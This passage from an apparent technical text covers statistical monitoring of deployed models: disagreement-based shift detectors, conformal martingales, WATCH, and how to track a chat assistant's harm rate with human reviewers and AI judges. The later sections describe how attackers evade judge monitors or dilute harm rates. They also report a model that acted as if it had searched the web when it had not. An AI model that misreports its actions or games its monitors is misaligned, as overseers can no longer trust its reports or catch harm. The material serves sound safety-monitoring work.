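The rivals differ from the deployed model only in the last layer, and at first they mostly agreed with it. Nguyen and colleagues made them more varied by picking classes at random and by adding a temperature, a setting that makes the probabilities more or less even. At a temperature of 1, the chance that a simulated rival disagrees with the model on a case is exactly one minus the probability the model gives to its own answer. If the model is 90% confident about each of 100 cases, a rival disagrees with it on about ten, and the rival that disagrees most, out of 100 rivals, does so on about 18. At 80% confidence, these numbers rise to 20 and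 about 30.

At that temperature, D3M is therefore close to a test of the model's average confidence, the proxy Schirmer and colleagues use. Like any such test, it can miss errors the model makes with high confidence.

The random draws also add noise, because the highest disagreement rate depends on them as well as on the sample of cases and K. Repeating the calibration many times stabilizes the threshold, but the rate for a new batch still comes from one run, so two runs on the same batch can fall on opposite sides of the threshold. This noise reduces power but doesn't increase false alarms, because the calibration values contain the same noise. A user who reran the monitor until it raised an alarm would lose the guarantee on false alarms.

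D3M's false alarm rate is approximately the chosen level when the new data follow the source distribution. Nguyen and colleagues also prove, under assumptions about the shift and the correct labels, that D3M detects harmful shifts and resists false alarms on harmless ones. But as shown earlier, their lemma linking disagreement to error requires a condition that no real shift can meet, so the proof gives little support for treating an alarm as evidence that error has risen.

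Nguyen and colleagues tested their method on the same three datasets used for the Detectron and on a large collection of hospital records, where the label was death within 14 days. They report detection rates competitive with standard methods on harmful shifts and few false alarms on harmless ones. The hospital records included both kinds of shift, so the experiments tested whether the method could distinguish between them, which the Detectron's power experiments did not.

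### Disagreement in tabular foundation models

The 2026 study that supplied the seven harmful and seven benign shifts at the start of this discussion also proposes a detector called Calibrated Anchor-Loss Disagreement (CALD). Nguyen and colleagues designed it for prior-fitted networks, which learn from millions of synthetic tables. Given a labelled table and some new rows, such a network predicts the new rows' labels without further training. Training a second network for comparison would take far too much computation, so CALD adjusts only the decoder, the final part of the network.

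CALD trains the decoder for 50 steps to answer a set of labelled source cases (the anchor set) correctly while contradicting the network's original answers on 128 new rows. It then measures the loss on the anchor set. If the new rows resemble the anchor cases, training the decoder to disagree on them also makes its anchor answers worse, so the anchor loss stays high. If the network represents the new rows very differently, the decoder can learn both tasks with little interference, and the anchor loss falls. CALD therefore raises an alarm when the anchor loss is unusually low.

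The mechanism shows in the approximate change in anchor loss at each step,

−η × (‖a‖² + a·d),

where η is the step size and a and d are the gradients of the anchor loss and the disagreement loss. For rows like the source data, a·d tends to be negative and slows the fall. Nguyen and colleagues prove that the anchor loss ends up lower under a sufficiently extreme shift, but the theorem's condition failed on all ten datasets where they checked it. The gradients themselves differed in the predicted direction on nine of the ten.

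The threshold comes from 50 calibration rounds on source data. With K rounds and no shift, the false alarm rate is at most α + 1/(K + 1), which is about 7% for α = 5% and K = 50. This guarantee doesn't cover the main results, because the researchers used known shifted data to choose the learning rate. A fixed learning rate gave similar detection on average.

The next table averages the alarm rates over the seven shifts of each kind. TabICL and TabPFN are the two networks tested with CALD.

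| Test | Alarms on harmful shifts | Alarms on benign shifts |
|---|---|---|
| CALD on TabICL | 95% | 43% |
| CALD on TabPFN | 77% | 53% |
| Drop in the model's confidence | 95% | 55% |
| Kernel two-sample test | 94% | 83% |

CALD is clearly more selective than the two-sample test. Its advantage over monitoring the model's confidence is much smaller and appears in only one of the two networks.

### Why disagreement and harm come apart

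One benign shift went from emergency to elective hospital admissions of patients with diabetes. The model's accuracy rose by 2.3 points, yet CALD raised an alarm on at least 92% of batches with either network. Nguyen and colleagues explain such cases with an exact formula for the drop in accuracy:

drop = E_S[(r − 1) × ℓ].

Here E_S is the average over source data, r is how many times more common a case is in deployment than at source, and ℓ is 1 if the model gets the case wrong and 0 otherwise. Cases the model gets right contribute nothing. If a shift rearranges the 90% of cases that a model gets right and leaves the other 10% as they were, accuracy doesn't change, but the whole rearrangement can affect the anchor loss.

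Within one kind of shift, a stronger signal can mean more harm. When researchers gradually added images with misleading backgrounds to a set of bird photographs, CALD became better at detecting the shift as accuracy fell. This relation does not hold between datasets. With TabPFN, the anchor loss fell by 0.352 on the diabetes data, where accuracy had risen, and by only 0.069 on the tissue images, where accuracy had dropped by 8.9 points.

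The signal can also stay unchanged when the harm is severe. On ten datasets, the researchers changed the relation between inputs and labels but not the inputs themselves, which lowered accuracy by 52 to 98 points. On nine of the ten, CALD distinguished the altered data from source data no better than it did without any shift.

### Adding a harm signal

To suppress alarms on benign shifts, Nguyen and colleagues add a second signal, the drop in confidence. This is the average probability the model assigns to the right answers on the anchor set minus the average probability it assigns to its own answers on the new batch. The combined detector raises an alarm only if CALD detects a shift and the drop in confidence exceeds a threshold. For example, if the two averages are 88% and 87% and the threshold is five points, the detector raises no alarm even if CALD detects a shift.

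The proof that the drop in confidence approximates the drop in accuracy relies on strong assumptions. The new data must be a mixture of source data and inputs so far from it that the model gives them all the same prediction. The model's confidence in that prediction must also match how often it is right, which nobody can verify without labels. If a model is 95% confident about patients with a new disease but right about only half of them, the second signal will block a correct alarm.

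Without a shift, the combined detector raises false alarms no more often than either signal alone. After a shift, new batches are no longer interchangeable with the calibration batches, and Nguyen and colleagues state that no absolute bound on false alarms is then possible. This agrees with the two-worlds argument about label-free tests.

The remaining guarantee is that the combined detector raises no more false alarms than CALD alone, because the second signal can remove alarms but never add them. On records of a Portuguese bank's sales calls, accuracy fell by 4.4 points and the shift counted as benign, but CALD alone raised an alarm on at least 98% of batches. The guarantee would therefore still allow a false alarm on nearly every batch.

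## Tests that adjust to changed inputs and alarm on what remains

Tests based on disagreement react to changed inputs even when the model handles those inputs well. If labels arrive for recent cases, a monitor can instead use the model's past errors on similar inputs to estimate how large its errors should be on the new ones, and raise an alarm only if the actual errors don't match the estimate. This approach grew out of conformal test martingales, which test whether a stream of data has changed at all.

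### Ranking each new error among earlier ones

A conformal test martingale starts from a score for how strange each case is. Suppose a model predicts how many days patients will stay in hospital, and the score is the size of its error. The p-value of the n-th case is the share of the n scores so far that are larger, with ties broken at random:

p_n = (number of larger scores + u × number of equal scores) / n.

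Here u is a random number between 0 and 1, and the scores equal to the new score include the new score itself. If the data are exchangeable, meaning that every order of the cases is equally probable, the new score is equally likely to take any rank. The p-values are then independent and uniform between 0 and 1. If a shift makes errors larger, small p-values become more common.

A gambler can bet on small p-values by multiplying the wealth by 1.5 − p at each case. This factor averages exactly 1 when the p-values are uniform, so the wealth is a wealth process and Ville's inequality limits false alarms. Suppose the first nine errors were 0.2, 0.5, 0.8, 1.0, 1.1, 1.4, 1.7, 2.0 and 2.6 days, and set u to 0.5 for simplicity. Four more patients then change the wealth as follows:

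| New error (days) | Larger scores | p-value | Factor | Wealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1 | 0 of 10 | 0.05 | 1.45 | 1.45 |
| 2.3 | 2 of 11 | 0.23 | 1.27 | 1.85 |
| 3.5 | 0 of 12 | 0.04 | 1.46 | 2.69 |
| 0.9 | 9 of 13 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 2.07 |

Each new error joins the pool, which weakens later evidence. An error of 3.0 days would have had a p-value of 0.05 as the tenth case, but its p-value as the fourteenth is 0.18 because two larger errors arrived in between. If the shift lasts, large errors become normal and the wealth stops growing.

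### Retraining when the wealth grows

In *Retrain or not retrain*, Vovk, Petej and colleagues (2021) proposed using these martingales to decide when to retrain a model. They divide the training data into three parts. For each part, they train a model on the other two and run a martingale on the held-out part and then on the new data. They retrain once two of the three martingales reach a wealth of 100. Each martingale has at most a 1% chance of a false alarm, so the expected number of false alarms is at most 0.03 and the chance of two or more is at most 1.5%.

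Vovk and colleagues tried the martingales on models trained to predict the quality of white wines. After 1,000 more white wines, the stream switched to red ones, on which the models were less accurate. With the actual minus the predicted quality as the score, a martingale reached 100 after a median of 55 red wines for a neural network and 70 for a random forest. With the size of the error as the score, the delays were 88 and 222 wines. The distance from the nearest training input, a score that ignores the labels, gave the shortest delay, 29 wines. Vovk and colleagues point out that a score based on errors can stay unaffected by a covariate shift that the model handles well, in which case no retraining is needed.

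Even such a score doesn't compare the model with a benchmark. Podkopaev and Ramdas simulated a slow benign drift, in which the share of class 1 rose from 10% to 45%, and a slow harmful drift, in which it rose from 50% to 85%. The two drifts produced similar curves. By the formula given earlier, the error rate rises from 8.7% to 18.0% in the benign drift and from 19.3% to 28.6% in the harmful one, an increase of 9.3 percentage points in both. The martingale measures only this change within the stream, so a threshold low enough to catch the harmful drift would probably also produce alarms on the benign one.

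Here too, the gambler's wealth shrinks during long stable periods. In simulations by Vovk and colleagues, the median wealth after a million cases without a shift was about 10⁻¹⁷²⁰. *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales* (Bhattacharyya and Ramdas, 2026) proves that the detection delay can grow in proportion to the time before the change. With restarts like those of e-detectors, the delay grows only with the logarithm of that time.

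Ranking each score against a fixed reference sample keeps new errors out of the comparison pool. But the p-values then all depend on the same sample, and bets could profit from its chance features even without a shift. Liu, Prinster and Orabona (2026), in *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times*, build on a method that deducts from every bet's payoff to allow for error in the reference sample. When a shift followed 4,000 to 8,000 stable cases, their version, which also restarts, detected it two to five times faster than earlier conformal martingales. *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales* (2026) avoids the deduction by using the exact distribution of the next rank given the earlier ranks. All these methods still test for any change in the scores, harmful or not.

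### Weighting old cases to match the new inputs

Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025), in *WATCH*, change the null hypothesis itself. Their null allows the inputs to shift, as long as the relation between input and label stays the same and the monitor has estimated the input shift correctly. The monitor gives each old case a weight proportional to

w(x) = g(x) / f(x),

where f is the density of the old inputs and g that of the new ones. The weights, including one for the new case, add up to 1. The p-value is then the total weight of the cases with larger scores, plus u times the weight of those with equal scores.

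Suppose 80 of 100 earlier patients were under 65 and 20 were 65 or older. The model was wrong by more than three days for 4 of the younger patients (5%) and 8 of the older ones (40%). Now half of new patients are 65 or older. If the model is as accurate as before within each age group, it will be wrong by more than three days for 22.5% of new patients.

Without weights, an error of just three days gets a p-value of about 12/100, or 0.12. Smaller p-values now occur 22.5% of the time, so a gambler who bets on them will profit. With weights, each younger patient counts 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 times and each older one 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 times. The p-value becomes (4 × 0.625 + 8 × 2.5)/100 = 0.225, which matches how often larger errors occur, and the gambler no longer has an advantage. (The calculation leaves out the new patient's own small weight.)

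The models in this study output conformal prediction intervals. Each interval contains every label whose p-value would exceed a chosen level. If that level is 10%, the interval covers the true label 90% of the time under the null. The same weights therefore adjust both the alarm and the model's uncertainty estimates. In the example, the intervals would become wider.

### Diagnosing the cause from two martingales

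WATCH runs two martingales side by side. The first monitors only the inputs, using the distance to the nearest old input as its score. The second monitors the model's errors and at first gives all cases equal weight. Once the wealth of the input martingale passes a threshold, the monitor starts to estimate the weights, stops adding new cases to the comparison pool and uses weighted p-values from then on. The combination of alarms suggests a cause:

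| Input martingale | Weighted martingale | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | No alarm | Benign covariate shift, which the weights absorb |
| Alarm | Alarm | Harmful covariate shift, too extreme for the weights |
| No alarm | Alarm | Concept shift |

The input martingale and the weights need no labels, but the weighted martingale needs the true label of every case it scores. If labels take two weeks to arrive, an input alarm can come two weeks before anyone can tell whether the weights correct for the shift.

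Diagnosing the cause of a shift is useful because different causes need different responses. *What Changed?* (Oda, 2026) compared several responses on simulated streams. When the labelling rule changed, retraining raised accuracy from 60% to 86%. When only the inputs changed, retraining used 2,000 labels and raised accuracy by 0.2 percentage points.

However, the second row of the table is ambiguous, because a covariate shift and a concept shift that happen together can also trigger both alarms. Such mixtures may be common. Oda found that all five documented changes in a benchmark stream of insect data altered both the inputs and their relation to the labels. A hospital that mistook such a mixture for a pure covariate shift might collect more data on the new kinds of patient but keep old labels that had become wrong.

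### Delays and false alarms

Prinster and colleagues tested a benign shift using a neural network and data from a US survey of medical expenses. After 500 of 3,000 test cases, the stream shifted towards younger, more educated people, whose expenses are easier to predict. Averaged over 200 runs, the ordinary martingale raised an alarm even though the unadjusted intervals now covered the true value more often than the intended 90%. The weighted version narrowed the intervals, kept coverage near 90% and raised no alarm. Results were similar for bike rentals and superconductor properties.

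For concept shifts, the researchers altered the labels depending on the inputs. They compared WATCH with Podkopaev and Ramdas's test, using a tolerance of zero and counting a loss whenever the interval missed the true value. The table gives average delays in cases, first with a lifetime false alarm rate of 1% and then with an average run length of 20,000:

| Dataset | WATCH, 1% | Risk test, 1% | WATCH, run length | Risk test, run length |
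|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical expenses | 116 | 537 | 102 | 111 |
| Bike rentals | 190 | 603 | 156 | 154 |
| Superconductors | 173 | 803 | 143 | 193 |

Under the lifetime guarantee, WATCH was three to five times faster than the risk test. One likely reason is that WATCH uses the rank of every error, while the risk test records only whether the interval missed. The risk test also has to allow for uncertainty about the source risk. With the weaker guarantee, WATCH's advantage almost disappeared on two of the three datasets. Ordinary conformal martingales were about as fast as weighted ones, so weighting caused little delay here.

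On corrupted images of digits and objects, WATCH raised about a third as many unnecessary alarms as ordinary martingales. On the object photographs with the worst corruption, its average delay was 130 cases, compared with 170 for ordinary martingales. These comparisons may favour WATCH, because the researchers mixed some corrupted images into its validation data to improve the weights.

Oda's independent re-implementation gave more mixed results. WATCH detected strong changes very quickly, catching a new labelling rule within 34 to 51 cases, and it correctly diagnosed every shift it detected. But it missed three of five subtler changes in the labelling rule. It also raised false alarms on two of five other streams that had no shift, at every threshold Oda tried, up to 10,000. Oda was testing a rival method on a handful of streams, and used a restarting version of WATCH that guarantees only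 an average run length. Still, the false alarms suggest that unstable weights can cause alarms by themselves.

### Estimated weights and inputs outside the old range

WATCH estimates the weights by training a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones, and it updates the classifier as cases arrive. If the classifier learns from equal numbers of each and gives an input an 80% chance of being new, the weight is 0.8/0.2 = 4. A classifier that is not flexible enough for the shift estimates the weights badly, which can itself cause an alarm. This happened with logistic regression in one simulation by Prinster and colleagues, where no straight line could separate old from new inputs. When a small neural network replaced logistic regression, the monitor adapted to the same shift without an alarm.

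Large weights also make the ranking imprecise. Pournaderi (2026), in *Weighted conformal prediction under covariate shift*, shows that the size of the error depends on the average squared weight over the old data. In the hospital example this average is about 1.56, so 100 old patients are about as informative as 64 drawn from the new population. If only 1% of the old patients had been over 65, the average would be about 25, and 100 old patients would be about as informative as four new ones.

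When the old data contain no comparable cases, no weights can correct the shift. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) states the formal condition that every input that occurs in deployment must have had a positive probability under the old distribution. In practice, the classifier gives an unfamiliar case a very large weight. Once that weight reaches 10% of the total, a 90% interval has to include every possible label. WATCH then sets u to zero, which makes the p-value as small as possible. If the new case has 60% of the weight, its p-value is at most 0.4, and a gambler betting on small p-values gains at least 10%. After 49 such cases in a row, the gambler's wealth would pass 100 even if the model had been right every time.

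The false alarm guarantee is only approximate once WATCH starts to adapt. Prinster and colleagues acknowledge that freezing the comparison pool makes the p-values depend on one another. Their theorem requires either a fresh pool for each new case or a pool so large that its scores match the source distribution exactly, and it assumes that the weights are correct. *The Premise Is the Problem* (2026) notes that when a model updates its own parameters, the adaptation can also amplify the dependence between successive scores. A user who wants firmer control could specify beforehand which input shifts are acceptable and test for larger ones, as *Anytime-Valid Confirmation of Covariate Balance for Prespecified Corrections* (2026) proposes.

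### Failed adjustment or excess risk

WATCH raises an alarm when the adjusted prediction fails, whereas Podkopaev and Ramdas's test raises one when the risk exceeds a tolerance. The two tests can therefore disagree, as in the hospital example. Let the loss be 1 if the prediction is wrong by more than three days and 0 otherwise. The risk rises from 12% to 22.5% because there are more older patients. With a tolerance of five percentage points, the limit is 17%, so the shift is harmful and the risk test will eventually raise an alarm. With correct weights, WATCH will very probably raise no alarm and diagnose a benign covariate shift, because the model is as accurate for each age group as before.

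The criteria can also disagree in the opposite direction. Suppose a new treatment makes recovery more regular and halves every error. Most p-values are now large. WATCH bets on large p-values as well as small ones, so it raises an alarm and reports a concept shift. The risk test should not raise an alarm, because the risk has fallen.

The better criterion depends on how the hospital uses the predictions. If staff plan beds using the intervals, wider but accurate intervals may be acceptable, and an alarm about intervals that have become too wide is useful. If staff use only the predicted number of days, the adjustment doesn't help them and they need the risk test. The two tests can use the same labels, so a hospital can run both and divide the permitted false alarm rate between them. If only the risk test then raises an alarm, it is probably because the mix of patients has changed, in which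 case old records of similar patients are still valid for retraining.

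## Turning a language model safety property into a trackable risk

Most of the models discussed so far make predictions that turn out right or wrong, such as whether a patient will die within two weeks. A chat assistant's safety is harder to score because someone must first define a harmful reply and decide who identifies one. After that, safety is an expected loss, so the tests for a fixed ceiling apply to it.

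Suppose a company runs a chat assistant that handles 100,000 conversations a day, and promises that at most 0.1% of them will contain a harmful reply. The assistant is invented, so every figure about it is a calculation and not a measurement. Before the company can start a monitor, it has to settle five things:

| Item | Choice for the assistant |
|---|---|
| Unit | One conversation, closed 24 hours after its first message |
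| Loss | 1 if any reply breaks a written harm policy, otherwise 0 |
| Source risk | 0.06%, from 60 harmful conversations in 100,000 before release |
| Limit | A fixed ceiling of 0.1% |
| Labels | Trained reviewers, who read randomly chosen conversations |

### Choosing the unit and the loss

A 0.1% rate of harm means something different for replies than for conversations. Suppose every conversation has ten replies and 0.1% of all replies are harmful. If the harmful replies occur independently, about 1% of conversations contain at least one. If they all occur in conversations where every reply is harmful, only 0.1% of conversations do.

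Published work uses several units. In *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026), the unit can be a word fragment, a reasoning step or a whole reply. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues grade one reply at a time in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) rate whole conversations with Claude for their potential to distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. They found that distorted beliefs usually built up over the conversation, so a reviewer who saw only one reply could miss them. Xie also prefers the whole interaction, because later prompts depend on earlier replies. For an agent that makes hundreds of tool calls in one task, the natural unit is the task, with a loss of 1 if any action does harm.

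If the loss counts harmful replies, the risk depends on the users as well as the model. Suppose 1% of conversations include a harmful request and the assistant complies with 10% of those requests, so 0.1% of conversations contain a harmful reply. If harmful requests become twice as common, that rate doubles even though the assistant behaves as before. A company responsible for the total harm should count this as a breach of its limit on the overall rate. To detect a change in the model's behaviour, it should instead look only at harmful requests and set a 10% ceiling on compliance.

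An assistant that refused every request would satisfy both ceilings. The company therefore needs a second loss, equal to 1 when the assistant refuses a harmless request, with its own ceiling and test.

Severity scores are a third option. Sharma and colleagues use four levels, from none to severe. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) uses a judge that scores replies from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25, and counts scores of 0.75 or higher as harmful. Such a cutoff suits a promise about serious harm better than average severity does. Like the weighted losses discussed earlier, an average can hide changes in grave cases behind changes in mild ones.

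### Setting the source risk and the ceiling

Small test sets can't establish a source risk this low. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) points out that 2,000 test runs typically produce no failures, and that a count of zero doesn't give the failure rate. With no harmful conversations in 2,000, the true rate could still be as high as 0.15% at 95% confidence, which is above the company's ceiling. With 60 in 100,000, the upper bound is about 0.074%.

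A model can also answer the same prompt harmlessly once and harmfully later. Angell and colleagues put 313 harmful questions to five safety-trained models. One of them, Llama-3.1-8B, gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the questions when it always chose the most probable next word. When the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each question, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the questions.

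One method estimates such small probabilities with fewer samples by altering a copy of the model so that it gives harmful answers more often. It samples from the copy and weights each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the copy. The results matched the brute-force estimates with a tenth to a twentieth of the samples. But each estimate applies to a single prompt, and ordinary rewordings of the prompt changed the estimate by orders of magnitude, so a source risk still has to average over realistic prompts.

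The ceiling should depend on how much the model is used and how serious the harm is. For the invented assistant, a 0.1% ceiling would allow 100 harmful conversations a day. Sharma and colleagues found severe potential for distorted beliefs in 0.076% of real conversations. At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such cases daily. If a single case would be a disaster, the company should investigate every suspected case rather than rely on a ceiling.

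### The cost of rarity

Suppose the true rate has doubled to 0.2%. The best bet then doubles the gambler's wealth at every harmful conversation and reduces it by 0.1% at every harmless one, so about 690 harmless conversations cancel one harmful one. The average growth of log wealth per labelled conversation is

0.002 × ln 2 + 0.998 × ln(0.998/0.999) ≈ 0.000387.

With a false alarm rate of 5%, the rough calculation from the earlier example with a 5% ceiling gives an average wait of about 7,700 labelled conversations.

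A cleverer test on the same labels would not help much. Agrawal, Ram and Ramdas (2025), in *On Stopping Times of Power-one Sequential Tests*, prove a lower limit for independent cases. Any sequential test that keeps the false alarm rate at δ and is certain to detect a breach eventually needs at least ln(1/δ) divided by this best growth rate on average. The same calculation gives the other rows of the table:

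| Ceiling | True rate | Labelled conversations needed | Harmful ones among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.15% | 27,700 | 41.5 |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 7,700 | 15.5 |
| 0.1% | 0.3% | 2,300 | 6.9 |
| 0.1% | 1% | 210 | 2.1 |
| 0.01% | 0.02% | 77,500 | 15.5 |

To detect a doubling in the rate of harm, the test needs about 15 harmful conversations, however rare they are. If harm is ten times rarer, reviewers have to read ten times as many conversations to find those 15. At 200 conversations a day, they would need 39 days to detect a doubling from 0.1% to 0.2%. In that time the assistant would have had about 7,700 harmful conversations, twice as many as the promise allows.

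A test of compliance alone needs far fewer labels. If the assistant's rate of compliance with harmful requests rises from 10% to 20%, the best bet detects this after about 67 labelled requests. Reviewers would have to read about 6,700 random conversations to find that many harmful requests, but a harmful request may be quicker to spot than a harmful reply.

### A judge in place of reviewers

A judge can read all 100,000 conversations a day. Suppose it flags 90% of the harmful ones, which is its sensitivity, and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, relate the share of flagged conversations to the true rate:

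judged rate = false positive rate + (sensitivity − false positive rate) × true rate.

They reverse the null hypothesis and use this formula to certify models, but the formula also works for an ordinary monitor. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) models the same two error rates to estimate how often a model fails.

For the assistant, the true ceiling of 0.1% becomes a judged ceiling of 1.09%. If true harm doubles to 0.2%, the judged rate rises only to 1.18%, because most flags are false in either case. The best bet would need about 84,000 judged conversations to detect the doubling, which is still less than a day's traffic.

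Suppose the true harm rate stays at 0.1% but the mix of topics changes. The judge wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless everyday conversations and 3% of harmless conversations about sensitive subjects, such as crime fiction. If a fifth of harmless conversations are about sensitive subjects, the overall false positive rate is 1%. If their share grows to 28%, the false positive rate becomes 1.2% and the judged rate rises to 1.29%. This benign change raises the judged rate more than twice as much as a doubling of harm would. A gambler who bets on a doubling would raise a false alarm after about 24,000 conversations.

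A judge-only test therefore needs an assumption about the judge's errors. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that a correction based on known error rates remains unbiased when the true failure rate changes, provided the judge's error rates for good and for bad replies stay the same. The false alarm guarantee holds as long as neither the judge's false positive rate nor its sensitivity rises above the value used to set the judged ceiling. To detect harm, the test also needs the sensitivity not to fall too far. If attackers find a style of harmful reply that lowers the sensitivity to 40%, a true rate of 0.2% produces a judged rate of 1.08%, just below the ceiling.

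Separate ceilings for each topic would prevent the false alarm in the example, if the judge's error rates are stable within topics. Alternatively, the company could allow for a false positive rate of up to 1.2% by raising the judged ceiling to 1.29%. But if the false positive rate stayed at 1%, the true harm rate would have to exceed 0.32%, more than three times the promised ceiling, before the judged rate crossed that 1.29% ceiling.

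Measuring the judge's errors precisely enough also takes many human labels. If harm doubles, the judged rate moves by 0.09 percentage points. Even with 10,000 labelled harmless conversations, the standard error of the false positive rate is 0.1 points, which is larger than that change. Reviewers could have detected the doubling directly with fewer labels.

Lee and colleagues derive a general condition for a judge corrected in this way to give a more precise estimate than the same number of human labels alone. Under this condition, a judge that is right 99% of the time on both good and bad replies helps only if the failure rate is between about 1% and 99%. At a failure rate of 0.1%, the judge would have to be right 99.9% of the time. Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on human preferences between chatbot replies, and none was accurate enough for that task. Small judges can be much less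 accurate. The two used in *Detecting Is Not Resolving* (2026) agreed with people barely more often than they would by chance and overstated the rate of dangerous answers by a factor of 2.8 to 3.7.

The prediction-powered correction described earlier avoids the assumption by using fresh human labels, but with the judge in the example it would reduce the variance by only about 7%.

### Using the judge to choose what people read

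The judge is more useful for deciding which conversations reviewers should read. *Risk-limiting Financial Audits via Weighted Sampling without Replacement* (Shekhar, Xu and colleagues, 2023) applies this idea to company accounts. Auditors more often check the transactions that look most suspicious or valuable, and reweight the results as described earlier for partial labels. The paper proves that the wealth process stays fair under any random selection rule that depends only on past results.

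The same argument works for a stream of conversations. Suppose half of the labels go to flagged conversations and half to unflagged ones. At a true rate of 0.2%, flagged conversations make up 1.18% of traffic, so each harmful flagged conversation counts as 0.0118/0.5, or about 0.024, and each harmful unflagged one counts as 0.988/0.5, or about 1.98. The weighted loss then averages 0.18% from flagged conversations plus 0.02% from unflagged ones, which is the true rate. This average is correct no matter how inaccurate the judge is, as long as the company computes the weights from current traffic and every conversation has some chance of selection.

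About 15% of the flagged conversations are harmful, so reviewers find harm much faster. With the best bet, the alarm comes after about 250 labels instead of 7,700. Concentrating on flagged answers helps here because the judge catches 90% of the harm. It didn't help in the earlier example because the filter missed more than half.

The gain depends on the new harm being visible to the judge. Suppose the extra 0.1% is all a new kind of harm that the judge never flags. The previous best bet, about 36, would then lose wealth, and the alarm might never come. A bet of about 3 would raise the alarm after roughly 4,300 labels. If the gambler splits the initial wealth equally between the two bets, the alarm takes at most about 310 labels for visible harm and 5,300 for hidden harm, by the same rough calculation.

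Sharma and colleagues use a small model to screen conversations before a larger one rates them. The screen kept almost 90% of the relevant conversations. A monitor that labelled only the conversations that passed the screen would miss any rise in the kinds of harm that the screen removes.

### Several conversations from one user

A user who finds a prompt that defeats the assistant's safeguards may reuse it, and others may copy it. If a monitor scores conversations in the order they arrive, these repeats can cause false alarms even when the long-run rate is below 0.1%, much like the duplicated patient records described earlier.

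It is best to choose conversations at random after each day ends. The expected loss of a random draw is the share of that day's conversations that were harmful, no matter how the conversations depend on one another. The null hypothesis becomes that this share did not exceed 0.1% on any day, which is close to what the company promised. Strictly, reviewers should draw with replacement, but removing 200 of 100,000 conversations barely changes the makeup of the rest.

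A single user could still breach the ceiling by running a script that produces 150 harmful conversations in a day. If the company doesn't want one person to have that much influence, it can draw users at random and then read one conversation from each. The risk is then averaged over that day's users instead of over all their conversations.

### Many properties at once

*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) tracks 19 kinds of failure, from help with violence to false claims of having finished a task. Splitting a 5% false alarm rate equally among 20 tests raises each alarm threshold from 20 to 400. Because ln 400 is twice ln 20, this only doubles the number of labels needed, and reviewers can score the same conversation for every property. The company could give the most serious harms a larger share of the 5% to detect them sooner.

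Like the patient groups discussed earlier, topics need separate tests. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) runs one test for each combination of property and topic, with a threshold adjusted for the number of tests. When Li simulated a mild decline in one topic, a test that pooled all topics never detected it at any of three labelling budgets, while the separate tests did.

Suppose the assistant's harm rate rises from 0.1% to 1% in one topic that accounts for 5% of traffic. The overall rate rises only to 0.145%, and a pooled test would need about 34,000 random labels to detect the change. With 20 topics and a threshold of 400, the test for the affected topic needs about 430 labels from that topic, which takes about 8,500 random labels in all.

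### Attackers who adapt

When attackers learn to get harmful replies from the assistant, the harm is real, so an alarm is correct. The betting guarantee still holds because it allows for an adversary who sees the bets.

Attackers who adapt to the monitor are harder to handle because they can learn which harmful replies a judge misses. Schirmer and colleagues warn that a language-model monitor inherits its verifier's weakness to such attacks. Random human review is harder to evade, especially if the company selects conversations after they end, when neither the user nor the model can react. If the judge influences the selection, evading the judge slows detection but doesn't bias the weighted loss.

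Attackers can also dilute the rate with harmless conversations. If 200 of 100,000 conversations are harmful, adding 150,000 harmless ones lowers the rate from 0.2% to 0.08%. Counting each user once a day makes this harder, but attackers can open many accounts. The company could also set a second ceiling, on the share of harmful requests the model complies with, which harmless traffic would not dilute. Neither remedy works if an attacker spreads one harmful project over many conversations that each look innocent. The company would then need to assess a larger unit, such as all of an account's activity over a month, and reviewers would have far more to read.

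### Test prompts and real traffic

A source risk measured on artificial prompts can be badly wrong, partly because models recognise tests. Williams and colleagues asked a language model whether each record came from real use or a test. It labelled at least 98.9% of the records from each group of traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) proposes taking real conversations with an earlier model, cutting each one off after a user's message, and having the new model write the next reply. The method is meant to add to targeted evaluations and red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke failures. Across three releases, its forecasts of how often behaviors would occur were generally within a factor of two to five of the rates after release. The simulated conversations looked like tests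 about as rarely as real ones did.

The largest error for GPT-5.4 was much greater. The researchers forecast that the model would use its web browser as a calculator, while acting as if it had searched for something, in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies. After release, it did so in 35.2 of every 100,000. A monitor with a limit of twice the forecast would eventually have raised an alarm even if the model's behaviour had not changed since release. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and real software environments.

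Outside researchers can apply the method to public conversations. Sheahan and Carroll used a collection from 2023 and 2024, and their forecasts for recent models were off by a factor of about three on average. Errors were about 37 times as large for failures involving agents and tools, which rarely appear in conversations that old.

A fixed ceiling works best here because it needs no source risk. A company that also wants to detect smaller rises in risk can keep the ceiling and measure a new source risk from randomly chosen, human-labelled conversations in the first weeks after release.

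### Updates to the model

Companies often replace models, and they change the instructions, filters and tools around them. Williams and colleagues found that a typical failure rate varied more within the life of one model than between successive models, though they note that changes to the instructions may explain part of this. For monitoring purposes, each replacement or change creates a new version of the assistant.

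With a fixed ceiling, one wealth process can run across all versions, because the proof requires only that the expected loss on the next conversation is at most 0.1%, whichever version produced it. But the wealth mixes evidence about different versions. Suppose the wealth rises to 15 under a bad version, and the company replaces that version with a good one. The next harmful conversation could double the wealth and trigger an alarm. The alarm would be correct for the whole period but poor evidence about the new version.

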